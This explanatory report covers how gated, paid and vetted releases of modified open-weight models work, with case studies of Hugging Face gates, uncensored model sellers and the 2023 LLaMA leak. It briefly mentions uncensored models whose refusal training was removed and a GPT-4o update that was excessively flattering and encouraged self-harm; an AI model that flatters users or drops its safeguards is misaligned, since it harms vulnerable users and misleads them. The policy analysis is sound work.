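# Gated and licensed distribution of modified open-weight AI models: what it can control after download

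## What is a modified open-weight model, and who handles it between developer and user?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights outsiders can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns from examples during training and uses to calculate its replies. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, change it and pass the result on. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the largest public repository of model files, counted more than two million public models on its site, though about half had fewer than 200 downloads.

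Some developers and hobbyists require visitors to pass a gate before downloading a model. A gate is any required step, such as accepting terms, giving a name, paying or signing a confidentiality agreement. The terms usually include a licence, which is legal permission to use the model within stated limits. They sometimes also include an acceptable use policy, which is a list of forbidden uses that binds only if the law makes it part of an agreement or licence. After the download, the file is on a computer the developer does not own, and it is much less clear what the conditions can still do.

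Developers release open-weight models under many kinds of licence, and most of these models are not open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open source only if its developer also publishes essentials such as source code and training data, on terms that let people freely use, modify and share the model. Meta's Llama models usually don't qualify, because Meta restricts their use by licence and withholds the training code.

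### How people make new models from old weights

A modified model is one made by changing another model's weights. A repackaged copy is the same model in a smaller or different file format, usually made by a third party. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, with four types of descendant: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations.

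Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a new and usually much smaller set of examples until it does a particular job better. This produces a full new set of weights. An adapter has a similar effect but takes less computation to train. The modifier leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra set of numbers, which is useless unless the user loads it alongside the base model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model, for example by averaging them. It works only with related models, so the experiments in *Model Merging* (2026) used models that shared a base, mainly descendants of Mistral-7B.

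Quantization is the usual form of repackaging. It stores each weight with fewer binary digits (bits), so the model takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware but loses some quality. A model with 8 billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. The rounding changes the weights, but it doesn't train the model to do anything new.

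In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so distillation mostly falls outside both categories. An uncensored model is clearly a modified model, because someone has deliberately weakened or removed its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Estimates of the number of modified models vary widely. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. By August, Hugging Face's figure had reached 151,448, according to Constellation Research, while Alibaba put the number above 300,000 in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). Counting is difficult partly because the metadata, the short structured description that accompanies a model's files, can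 be incomplete. Laufer and colleagues built their trees from metadata tags, so the trees omit any model whose uploader didn't name its parent.

### Five parties, and one invented model

The base developer trains the original model and releases its weights. A modifier changes those weights. A repackager compresses or converts somebody else's model without meaning to change what it does. A host, such as Hugging Face, stores the files and offers them for download. The end user runs the model or uses a product that runs it. One person or company can fill several of these roles.

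Suppose a fictional company, Tern Labs, trains Tern-8B, a general chat model with 8 billion weights, and uploads it to a host. Tern asks each visitor to accept a licence that forbids certain uses. A veterinary nurse in Leeds, the modifier in this example, accepts the licence, downloads the 16-gigabyte file, fine-tunes the model on several thousand anonymised case notes and uploads the result as Tern-Vet. A volunteer who runs a popular repackaging account then downloads Tern-Vet, reduces it to 4 bits per weight and publishes the 4-gigabyte version on the same host. A farm vet in Spain finds that version through a desktop app, downloads it and runs it offline.

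The farm vet has never visited Tern's page and may not know that Tern exists. Whether the vet encountered a gate or terms depended on what the nurse and the volunteer put on their own pages. Tern knows about the two later uploads only if somebody mentioned them or it searched for them.

Real lineages can run longer. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 in a five-generation tree. Eighteen came directly from the base model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantizations. The other 128 descend from two of those fine-tunes.

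Many people evidently get open-weight models from repackagers, accounts that mainly convert other people's models, rather than from the firm that trained them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal download logs, counting each user at most once a day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Three repackagers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. The first alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded base developer. Downloads are only a proxy for use, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. People who modify models also get them from repackagers. In Hugging Face's August 2026 figures, which Constellation Research quotes, the third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized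 and ready-to-tune builds.

### The range of release

Tern chose to require a click before anyone could download its weights. Each of its other options would have left it with different powers over the model.

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it update the model? | Can it revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider only | Yes, by logging and screening requests | Yes, for every user at once | Yes, by blocking an account or closing the service |
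| Download by approved people | The developer and the people it has vetted | No, but it knows who received the file | It can offer a new version | It can refuse further downloads and ask for deletion |
| Download after a click | Anyone who accepts the terms | No, though it may have a list of accounts that accepted | It can offer a new version | It can close the page; existing copies stay |
| Unrestricted download | Anyone | No; at most it sees a download count | It can offer a new version | It can close the page; existing copies stay |

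Hosted access means using a model on the provider's computers without receiving its weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider can identify users, limit their use and block them at any time. The provider can even let customers modify the model without giving them the weights. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's interface. With an open-weight model, the host has this control, and the host may not be the developer. If another firm downloads Tern-8B and sells access to it, that firm can monitor its customers and cut them off, but Tern cannot.

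Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the loss of control at the point where weights become publicly available. After that, a developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. Technically, the developer loses control earlier, when it first hands the weights to anyone outside, because an approved recipient's copy runs just as independently as a stranger's. Under approved download, the developer keeps only a list of names, which is of some use because people on a short list can expect to be contacted if the file turns up elsewhere.

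Meta's Llama series is a familiar example of models that people can download after a click. Gated models, some of which also require visitors to share personal information, made up about 3.6% of the 2025 downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined, and their share is growing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are close to unrestricted. On its help pages, OpenAI directs people to Hugging Face for the weights and to common programs such as Ollama and vLLM for running them on their own machines.

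### Access, promises and the file itself

Three kinds of control are easy to confuse here, because a single download page can involve all of them.

Access control determines who can get the file from a particular source. It includes click-through forms, payments, vetting and a host's decision to take a page down. Tern's gate restricts downloads from Tern's page, but it doesn't affect a second page with the same weights or a copy someone already has.

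Control by promise relies on what the holder has agreed to do or not do under a licence, a purchase contract or a confidentiality agreement. Unlike a gate, a promise can still restrict the holder after the download. But it works only if the holder keeps their word, or if somebody notices the breach and finds a court or a host willing to act on it. Some holders may not have promised anything, and it is far from clear whether the farm vet did.

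Technical control concerns what the file can do on anyone's computer. For example, a base developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The effect stays with the weights when they are copied, and no later recipient has to agree to it. The evidence for such filtering is mixed but not discouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and another in which a version used on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also seems to do little about simple tendencies such as toxic language. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

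The weakness of technical control is that the developer has to set it before release, and it applies to every user. A gate can admit a toxicologist and turn away a poisoner, but knowledge missing from the model is unavailable to both. Some safety measures are also separate from the weights, such as software that screens prompts and replies, which a downloader has to choose to install. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card, the document that describes the models, that some developers will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its hosted service.

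In the Tern example, the nurse encountered the gate and the licence, but the farm vet did not. Tern's choices about training data affected both of them, to the extent that the effects of those choices survived fine-tuning and compression.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded copy

A weights file is data, like a film or a spreadsheet. A user can ordinarily run it on their own machine without any contact with the developer, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Solaiman and colleagues list this independence among the benefits of running a model locally, since the user can keep the same version for as long as they like and no outside service can change or withdraw it. For the same reason, the developer cannot recall the file.

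Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are public, no one can roll back all the existing copies. OpenAI wrote that after releasing gpt-oss, it could not add further mitigations or revoke access. Casper and colleagues compare that release with GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

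Google offered its Gemma model both through AI Studio, a hosted service for developers, and as downloadable weights. In 2025 it withdrew Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had falsely accused her of a crime, as TechRadar reported in *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*. In a reply published by her office, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that developers had "already exported and deployed the same underlying model weights" in hundreds of applications. That number comes from Blackburn, who was arguing against Google, but she was right that closing a hosted service does not affect copies on other people's machines.

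Bengio and colleagues, however, regard removal by hosts as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although a motivated person can look for a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Hardware requirements also limit who can run the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in 8-bit form, at a cost of about $200,000. They also note that smaller models can avoid this limit, since a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer.

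Suppose Tern finds a serious fault in Tern-8B and deletes its page. New visitors can no longer get the model there. Tern-Vet and its compressed version stay up unless the nurse, the volunteer or the host removes them, and the farm vet's laptop keeps running the faulty copy. Tern can publish a corrected model, but it will help the farm vet only after the nurse repeats the fine-tuning on the new weights, the volunteer compresses the result, and the vet hears about the new version and chooses to install it.

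## How do click-through and purchase gates work?

A gate takes effect when someone requests the files from a host. Hugging Face offers a standard gate to anyone who publishes a model there, and some sellers of modified models have built paid gates on top of it.

### Requesting a model on Hugging Face

By default, anyone can download a public model from Hugging Face. An owner can gate a model by turning on access requests in its settings. Hugging Face's documentation, *Gated models*, describes how the requests work. Suppose Tern Labs has gated Tern-8B. The nurse in Leeds opens the model's page, logs in to a Hugging Face account, reads the conditions and clicks a button to agree, which shares the nurse's username and email address with Tern. The nurse has to request access in a browser, but after approval can also download the files with a script, using an access token (in effect, a password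 for software) tied to the account.

Under automatic approval, the default, the nurse gets the files at once and nobody at Tern has to look at the request. Under manual approval, the request stays on a pending list until Tern accepts or rejects it. Tern can also grant access to someone who never asked.

Hugging Face lets model owners request more than an email address, using text boxes, checkboxes, dates, a country list and menus of options. Its sample form has fields for company name, country and purpose, and a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use only. Text above the form commits applicants not to use the model in experiments that harm human subjects. The answers are self-reported. Hugging Face passes them to the owner, and its documentation describes no step at which anyone checks them. With automatic approval, applicants who give false answers still get access.

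Manual approval at least lets the owner question an applicant's answers. An owner with many applicants can screen them elsewhere and use a script to approve them through Hugging Face's API. Meta partly used this approach for the initial release of Llama 2, sending applicants to a form on its own website. Separate screening can confuse applicants. In a 2025 thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user described getting the model from Meta's site after Meta's gate on Hugging Face had rejected them. Another user replied that Hugging Face isn't normally involved in these decisions, so the rejection had come from Meta.

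A rejected user cannot simply apply again. In August 2026, landrock0720 posted *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, asking Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images. The user gave an affiliation (independent researcher) and a planned use, and offered to supply any missing details. Meta would have had to reset the rejected request before the user could submit a new one.

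Owners can also have Hugging Face block visitors from the European Union, which is useful if a model's licence prohibits distribution there. Hugging Face judges location by IP address, which indicates where a connection appears to come from and may not match where the person lives. The block works only on gated models.

### One person's approval, and how an owner takes it back

Hugging Face grants access to individual users, never to a whole organisation. If five people at the nurse's practice want Tern-8B from Tern's page, each has to make a request. An organisation that publishes a model can require its own members to apply too, although its administrators and the person who created the repository bypass the gate.

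This rule covers only downloads from the repository, so one approved person can still supply everyone else. The cloud company Exoscale explains in *deploy gated model* that a customer can import a gated model with the token of any user who can read the repository. Exoscale needs the token only while it creates the model on its system. It then uses its own stored copy, so the customer's colleagues can presumably use the model without going through the gate themselves. An approved person can also pass the file to strangers, as somebody did with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023.

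An owner can withdraw access at any time and without warning, even from someone whom the system approved automatically. Hugging Face provides three ways to do it:

- Rejecting the user closes the repository to them and blocks further requests.
- Cancelling the approval puts the existing request back on the pending list.
- Resetting the request removes access, sends the user an email and makes them agree to the terms again if they want to return.

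A reset could help an owner who has rewritten the terms, because everyone who comes back has to accept the new ones. But people who already have the file may have no reason to come back. If Tern rejects the nurse, the nurse keeps the file but loses access to the page and any corrected version Tern uploads there.

### What the owner finds out

Hugging Face lets the owner download a report on everyone who has requested access. It lists each person's username, profile name, email address and request status, along with the times of the request and any decision. The owner can also see the answers to any extra questions.

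Tern can see from the report when the nurse got permission, but the listed fields don't show whether the nurse downloaded the file, how many copies now exist, who else received one or what the nurse asked the model.

The email address is probably the most useful item. If Tern finds a serious fault, it can write to everyone who passed the gate, which it could not do after an unrestricted download. The message would reach the nurse but not the farm vet, who never gave Tern an address.

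### How common gates are

The 3.6% figure for gated downloads in 2025 comes from a sample of popular models. For each of the 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models. The sample contained 2,875 distinct models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators visited each model's page and recorded whether it had a gate, and whether users were asked for anything beyond a username and email address.

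Longpre and colleagues divide the 2025 total into two kinds of gate. Models that required visitors to accept conditions made up 2.4% of downloads, and models that combined conditions of use with a request for information made up 1.2%. Both figures were 0.0% up to 2022. The first kind's share rose to 1.0% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024, then fell to 2.4% in 2025. They also compare 2025 with all earlier years combined, and find that the first kind grew by a factor of 1.2 and the second by 1.7.

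These are shares of downloads, so they don't measure what proportion of models have gates. A small seller's repository would be very unlikely to enter a weekly top 200. The annotators also recorded each page as it was when they viewed it, so a model that was gated at launch but not later would count as ungated throughout. This could matter quite a lot, because Hugging Face describes early access to research models before a wider release as a common use of gates. When someone downloads an ungated copy of a gated model, the download also counts as ungated.

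In the same data, models whose licences included an acceptable use policy accounted for 9.7% of downloads in 2025. Even if every gated download had been of such a model, well over half of the downloads covered by a use policy would have had no gate, so users would not have had to click to accept the policy.

### A gate in front of a permissive licence

A gate and a licence are separate settings, and an owner can combine them in any way. Black Forest Labs, a developer of image-generation models, uses its gate to attach its licence. On the page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, a visitor who clicks "Agree" accepts a non-commercial licence and acknowledges an acceptable use policy. (Whether such a click makes a binding contract is a legal question with its own case law.)

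Other owners put a gate in front of a permissive licence, one that allows almost any use if the user keeps the notices. Hugging Face's sample settings for the EU block describe a model with a gate, a ban on EU visitors and the MIT licence. The block applies only to the repository, and the MIT licence allows anyone outside the EU who downloads the model to send a copy to someone in the EU.

The account huihui-ai, which publishes uncensored models, has similarly gated its version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Featherless.ai, a service that hosts models, labels it both Apache 2.0 and "Gated" in its listing, *huihui-ai/Qwen3-14B-abliterated* (2025). In late July 2026, huihui-ai still required visitors to share their contact information and accept a page of conditions before they could open the files.

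Most of those conditions are warnings that the model has much less safety filtering, that its replies may be unsuitable for children or public settings, and that it is best kept to research and testing. huihui-ai also recommends that users check the model's output. The firmest conditions require users to obey local law and take responsibility for the consequences, while huihui-ai accepts none. The gate therefore shows each visitor a disclaimer and records who agreed to it, but does little to screen visitors.

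Anyone who passes the gate can republish the files under Apache 2.0, and people have published other copies. On its own page, Huihui-ai points visitors to one on Ollama, a program and library for running models locally, and recommends a newer version. Featherless.ai lists that version as *huihui-ai/Huihui-Qwen3-14B-abliterated-v2* (2025), with the same licence and no "Gated" label. On Hugging Face itself, Mungert offers a repackaged copy, *Qwen3-14B-abliterated-GGUF*. Its page has no gate, and the licence field still contains the placeholder "More Information Needed".

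Mungert's page showed 1,750 downloads over a month in the summer of 2026, and huihui-ai's gated page showed 137, so most downloads of this model across the two pages bypassed its gate. The gate does not explain the whole difference, because the repackaged files run on ordinary computers, which would make them more popular anyway, and huihui-ai was already sending visitors to a newer version.

People waiting for access to a gated model quickly hear about ungated copies. In a 2024 forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had been waiting for Meta to approve access to several Llama models. Another user suggested looking for ungated uploads of the same models and named Unsloth as a source.

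### Buying a model from AIxFun eStudio

Hugging Face has no checkout for gated models. According to its documentation, an owner can require payment for approval, but has to collect the money elsewhere and then approve the buyer by script. AIxFun eStudio, a seller of modified image-generation models, does this through Ko-fi, a website where people pay creators for products and memberships.

AIxFun eStudio explains its purchase gate on the sales page for *SamDoesSexy Blend*, a model for glossy fantasy portraits from its June 2026 collection. The customer buys the model or joins a membership tier on Ko-fi, then links the email address of their Hugging Face account. Ko-fi's confirmation includes a link to a gated repository, where the customer clicks to request access. The seller's system checks for a matching purchase and approves the request within a minute, and the customer can then download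 the file. Free models also require a Ko-fi purchase, priced at zero.

The seller built this system out of frustration with Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai's early-access scheme let creators charge for only 15 days before a model had to become free, and the seller calculated that withdrawing earnings had come to cost about 55% of their original value. These are one creator's complaints, but they explain why the system was designed to let the seller charge for longer and keep more of the money. Controlling how buyers used the models seems to have been secondary.

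The licence restricts much more than the payment system does. In version 1.6 of its model licence, AIxFun eStudio (2025) gives the buyer a personal, revocable right to generate images, including for commercial use. Some restrictions apply to the repository and others to the buyer's own files.

| Term in the licence | Effect on the repository | Effect on files the buyer already has |
|---|---|---|
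| Matching a Ko-fi purchase to a Hugging Face account | Opens it to that account | None |
| Monthly expiry of membership | Closes it until the member renews | None stated |
| Download within 30 days of approval | A late buyer may be unable to request access again | None |
| No sharing, sublicensing or uploading elsewhere | None | A promise |
| No new models derived from the files, and no use of them to train or merge a competing model | None | A promise |
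| No running the model as a service for others | None | A promise |
| No transfer to listed countries, including Iran, Cuba and Russia | The seller could refuse a buyer it knew to be there | A promise |
| Termination after a breach | The seller can remove access | A promise to stop using the model and delete every copy |
| Changes to the licence at any time | New terms apply to anyone who keeps visiting | The seller treats continued use as acceptance |

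The seller can carry out everything in the middle column by changing a setting. Everything marked as a promise depends on the buyer keeping it. The licence forbids buyers to disable "automated licensing checks", but the only check it describes matches accounts at the repository. It doesn't mention anything in the file that could detect a lapsed membership or stop the model from running.

Members whose monthly membership lapses seem to be able to keep the models they have already downloaded, though the wording leaves some room for argument. The seller offers two memberships, one for the current month's models and one that adds all the earlier months. When either lapses, the member can no longer "access" the models until they renew, but the licence doesn't tell them to delete anything. It stays in force until the seller terminates it for a breach or other prohibited conduct, at which point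 the member must delete the models. The seller even advises buyers to download immediately, since a model might disappear from Hugging Face without notice.

The ban on derivatives would have barred the nurse in the Tern example from fine-tuning a purchased model on case notes, because that would create a derivative model even if the nurse never published it. The seller has more freedom with its own materials, and SamDoesSexy Blend is, as its name suggests, a blend of other models. The licence also forbids disparaging statements about the seller or its models, and terms like this raise separate problems for safety research.

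Like AIxFun, the modifier Ashen3 wrote its own rules. *Model Personal Use License (No Service, No Derivatives, No Redistribution) v1.1* lets people run an image model locally and sell the pictures, but requires a paid licence from anyone who wants to offer the model as a public or commercial image service. The paid use is relatively visible, because a public website that generates images is easier to notice than a model on somebody's home computer.

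### The question about FLUX.1 [dev]

Sellers of modified models usually depend on someone else's weights. AIxFun eStudio says that some of its products build on other models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0, Illustrious and FLUX.1 [dev], and that buyers must also follow those models' licences. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* is a popular base, and its page showed 619,718 downloads over a month in mid-2026.

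Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [dev] for non-commercial use. Under its terms, a use is non-commercial only to the extent that the user receives no direct or indirect payment from it, and a fine-tuned version counts as a derivative. People may distribute derivatives, but Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* requires them to include the licence and state that recipients get their rights directly from Black Forest Labs. Someone who bought a derivative would therefore have two sets of terms, one from the seller and one from Black Forest Labs.

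This leaves open whether a seller can charge for such a model. A seller could argue that the fee pays for their own training work, or for running the gate, and that the base model remains free. The words "direct or indirect" make that argument difficult, because few customers would pay for a modification they couldn't run with the base model. A seller can avoid the problem by getting separate permission, and Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences.

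None of this is evidence that AIxFun has broken the terms. Its licence covers a whole catalogue, including free models. A buyer can't tell from it which products are derived from FLUX.1 [dev], whether any of those were paid products, or whether the seller has a commercial licence. Anyone planning to rely on a paid model would need to know all three. AIxFun gives no assurance that the base models' licences are valid or up to date, and advises buyers to read them.

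### Selling access and keeping the weights

In September 2026 the startup Abliteration.ai began selling hosted access to an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The company does not offer its modified weights for download, as Fame Systems reported in *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). GLM-5.3's licence allows commercial reuse, so selling access to the modified model does not raise the same doubt as paid resale of FLUX.1 [dev] derivatives.

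A customer who stops paying Abliteration.ai can no longer run its model, while a lapsed AIxFun member keeps a working copy. Abliteration.ai can also charge by the amount of text processed, at about $5 per million tokens (word fragments) according to its *abliterated-model* page. AIxFun could not charge by use because it cannot count the images its buyers generate at home.

Hosting also makes it possible to apply rules to each request. Abliteration.ai's *Platform overview* describes an optional layer that business customers can use to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate requests. Amazon provides a related control in its cloud. Users who accept a gated model's licence there can normally fine-tune the model too, but Amazon's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models* explains how a customer's administrator can block those training jobs.

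A company with these powers may choose not to use them. By default, Abliteration.ai keeps no prompts or replies, only operational records such as token counts and times. Fame Systems points out that this protects customers doing sensitive security work but could leave investigators with too little information after an abuse. The company also doesn't require standard identity checks, because it considers them a poor way to tell legitimate users from abusive ones. That may be right at sign-up, but a verified name would still help to identify who was responsible for an abuse later.

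The service has some fixed limits. Its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* advertises models "without content restrictions", but according to Fame Systems, the company blocks content about self-harm and sexual content involving children. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the company is working on preventing violence. In the same article, the company argues that defenders need to reproduce harmful behaviour to prepare for it, while the critics quoted expect people to use such models to cause harm.

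Hosted access lets Abliteration.ai control only its own copy. Other developers have published uncensored versions of GLM-5.3, so a blocked customer could download one and run it on suitable hardware. Fame Systems observes that the startup's business depends mainly on hosting. Keeping a modified model on the developer's own computers would restrict access much more if nobody else could make a similar one from the same public base model.

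Under Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, a business runs the weights on its own systems but must report data such as the number of images it generates. Black Forest Labs may also require it to install software that tracks usage. When the licence ends, the business must delete the weights and any derivatives. These terms are meant to give Black Forest Labs the usage records and definite end to access that the provider of a hosted service gets automatically, but they rely on the customer to report honestly, leave any tracking software on and delete the files.

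### What payment adds

Payment gives a seller a second record of the customer, but not necessarily a reliable identity. AIxFun matches email addresses, and a person can open an email account under any name. A card payment normally leaves billing details with a payment company, which might help in a serious dispute, but the zero-price purchases leave none. If a paid model turns up on a file-sharing site, a list of 300 buyers narrows the search but doesn't identify the uploader. Sellers can in principle mark each buyer's copy differently, though AIxFun's licence doesn't mention this.

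The income itself may help more, because a creator who earns money from a model has a reason to search for unauthorised copies and ask hosts to remove them. With memberships, the seller can also withhold future models. AIxFun cannot control the files on a member's computer, but it can refuse that member next month's models, which gives anyone who wants them a reason to follow the rules. This is a weak deterrent for someone who needed only one file. AIxFun seems aware that single sales are vulnerable to copying, since its licence refuses all refunds on the grounds that the files are easy to copy, and describes the policy as a deterrent to piracy.

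A purchase is also better evidence of an agreement than a free download, because it has a date, a price and a deliberate decision to pay. But showing the licence only after payment can weaken that evidence. In AIxFun's published instructions, the licence comes up only at the final step, as a file in the repository, after the customer has paid. The licence includes advice not to buy if in doubt. A seller who wanted the clearest possible agreement would show the full terms before taking payment and record which version each buyer accepted. Black Forest Labs' commercial customers are easier to hold to their terms partly because a business that sells images under its own name is easier to find than a hobbyist known only by an email address, and has more to lose.

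## Can vetting keep weights within a chosen group?

A developer can check who applicants are and why they want the model, and give the weights only to people it approves. Meta did this with its first LLaMA models in 2023, but within about a week anyone could download them.

### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a set of four language models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Few researchers could study large models because training and running them took so much computing power, and Meta wanted smaller models to widen access. Meta (2023) offered the weights under a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academics, industry laboratories and people working in government or civil society could apply, and Meta would decide each application individually.

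On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the models on the message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central page for a host to close. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone proposed adding it to Meta's own code page. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that the researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the ones Meta had distributed and found them identical.

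Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended its release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Meta also told reporters that it would keep sharing its AI research (Fortune, 2023).

Meta began asking hosts to remove copies within days. On Hugging Face, osanseviero, in *Report*, announced that Meta wanted one page taken down as an unauthorised distribution, and invited Meta and the page's owner to discuss it in public. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent a notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a repository called llama-dl. In the notice, Meta (2023) alleged that most of the copies other users had made of llama-dl infringed its rights too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403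 repositories. One letter therefore dealt with hundreds of pages on GitHub, but it could not affect the torrents. (Whether copyright covers weights at all is disputed.)

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the leak regrettable but predictable and arguing that Meta should have known the model would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, what it had done to prevent copying and what takedown notices it had sent. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights and letting researchers use the model through an online interface or a restricted environment. A press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), described Meta's vetting and safeguards as apparently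 minimal.

Meta then widened access instead of vetting people more strictly. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers, and received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). That is about 900 an hour, far too many to investigate individually. The licence did set a limit at 700 million monthly users, when ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million. Fortune (2023) saw the limit as a sign that Meta had competitors in mind.

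Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023) attributes the change to a wish to make the technology more widely available, and doesn't mention the leak. By that September, people had downloaded Llama-based models more than 30 million times through Hugging Face. For Llama 3.1, Meta told users to read and accept the licence on Hugging Face and wait for approval, which had previously taken up to an hour. Meta still gated downloads, but it was no longer trying to keep the weights within a small group.

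### What the gate achieved before and after the leak

Meta's vetting delayed public access to LLaMA's weights by a week. The licence had a longer effect on people who wanted to stay on good terms with Meta. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, producing Alpaca, but withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes the irony that conscientious researchers would obey the rules while bad actors used the leaked copy.

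Chris Meserole, who then directed the Brookings Institution's work on AI, made a similar criticism in comments to CyberScoop. He thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". His description was probably more accurate in March than later that year, because the torrent soon made the model easy for hobbyists to get too.

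Approval also did not guarantee careful use. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-weight model into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega described the copy as a legitimate download. If he meant that Meta had approved the download, its vetting failed to prevent this use even without a leak.

### Why the size of the group matters

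Suppose Tern Labs sends Tern-8B to n approved researchers, each of whom has probability p of leaking it. The chance that a given researcher does not leak it is 1 − p. If the researchers act independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows p for a real group.

| Chance that one recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
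|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If each researcher had a 0.1% chance (p) of leaking the weights, a leak would become more likely than not once Tern's group passed about 690 people. To keep the overall risk below 5% with 1,000 recipients, Tern would need to reduce p to about 1 in 20,000, which would be hard to achieve with an application form.

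Time adds to the risk in the same way. If p is each researcher's chance of a leak in one year, 100 researchers who keep their copies for five years present the same risk as 500 who keep them for one year, which is about 39%. This is a reason to require recipients to delete their copies when a project ends.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one event can affect many recipients at once. UK Biobank, a British charity, gives researchers access to health data on 500,000 volunteers. Scientific journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data to GitHub along with their code. According to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, the charity had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. The researchers could make the same mistake without knowing each other or intending harm, because they were responding to the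 same publishing requirement.

A shared cause can make a first leak less likely than the formula suggests, if the average probability stays the same. Suppose there is a 90% chance that none of Tern's recipients will leak the model, and a 10% chance that the model becomes famous and each recipient's probability of leaking it rises to 1%. The average is still 0.1%, but with 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% instead of 63%, because the leaks would mostly happen together.

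That is only modestly reassuring, because the average will probably rise as the group grows. Tern would presumably approve the people it knew best first, and later applicants would be harder to check. Someone who is one of 1,000 recipients may also feel less exposed than someone who is one of ten. Both effects would raise p as n increases, so the formula would understate how fast the risk grows.

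A count of recipients can also easily be too low, since one approved professor may put the file on a laboratory server that 30 people can use.

### Stronger ways to restrict a group

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes matching the openness of a release to its risk. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeds a defined safety threshold but offers clear scientific benefits, developers could let only credentialed researchers download the weights. The paper suggests borrowing from UK Biobank and from dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database of genetic and health data. It also proposes secure "sandboxes" where other researchers could work with a model without receiving its weights.

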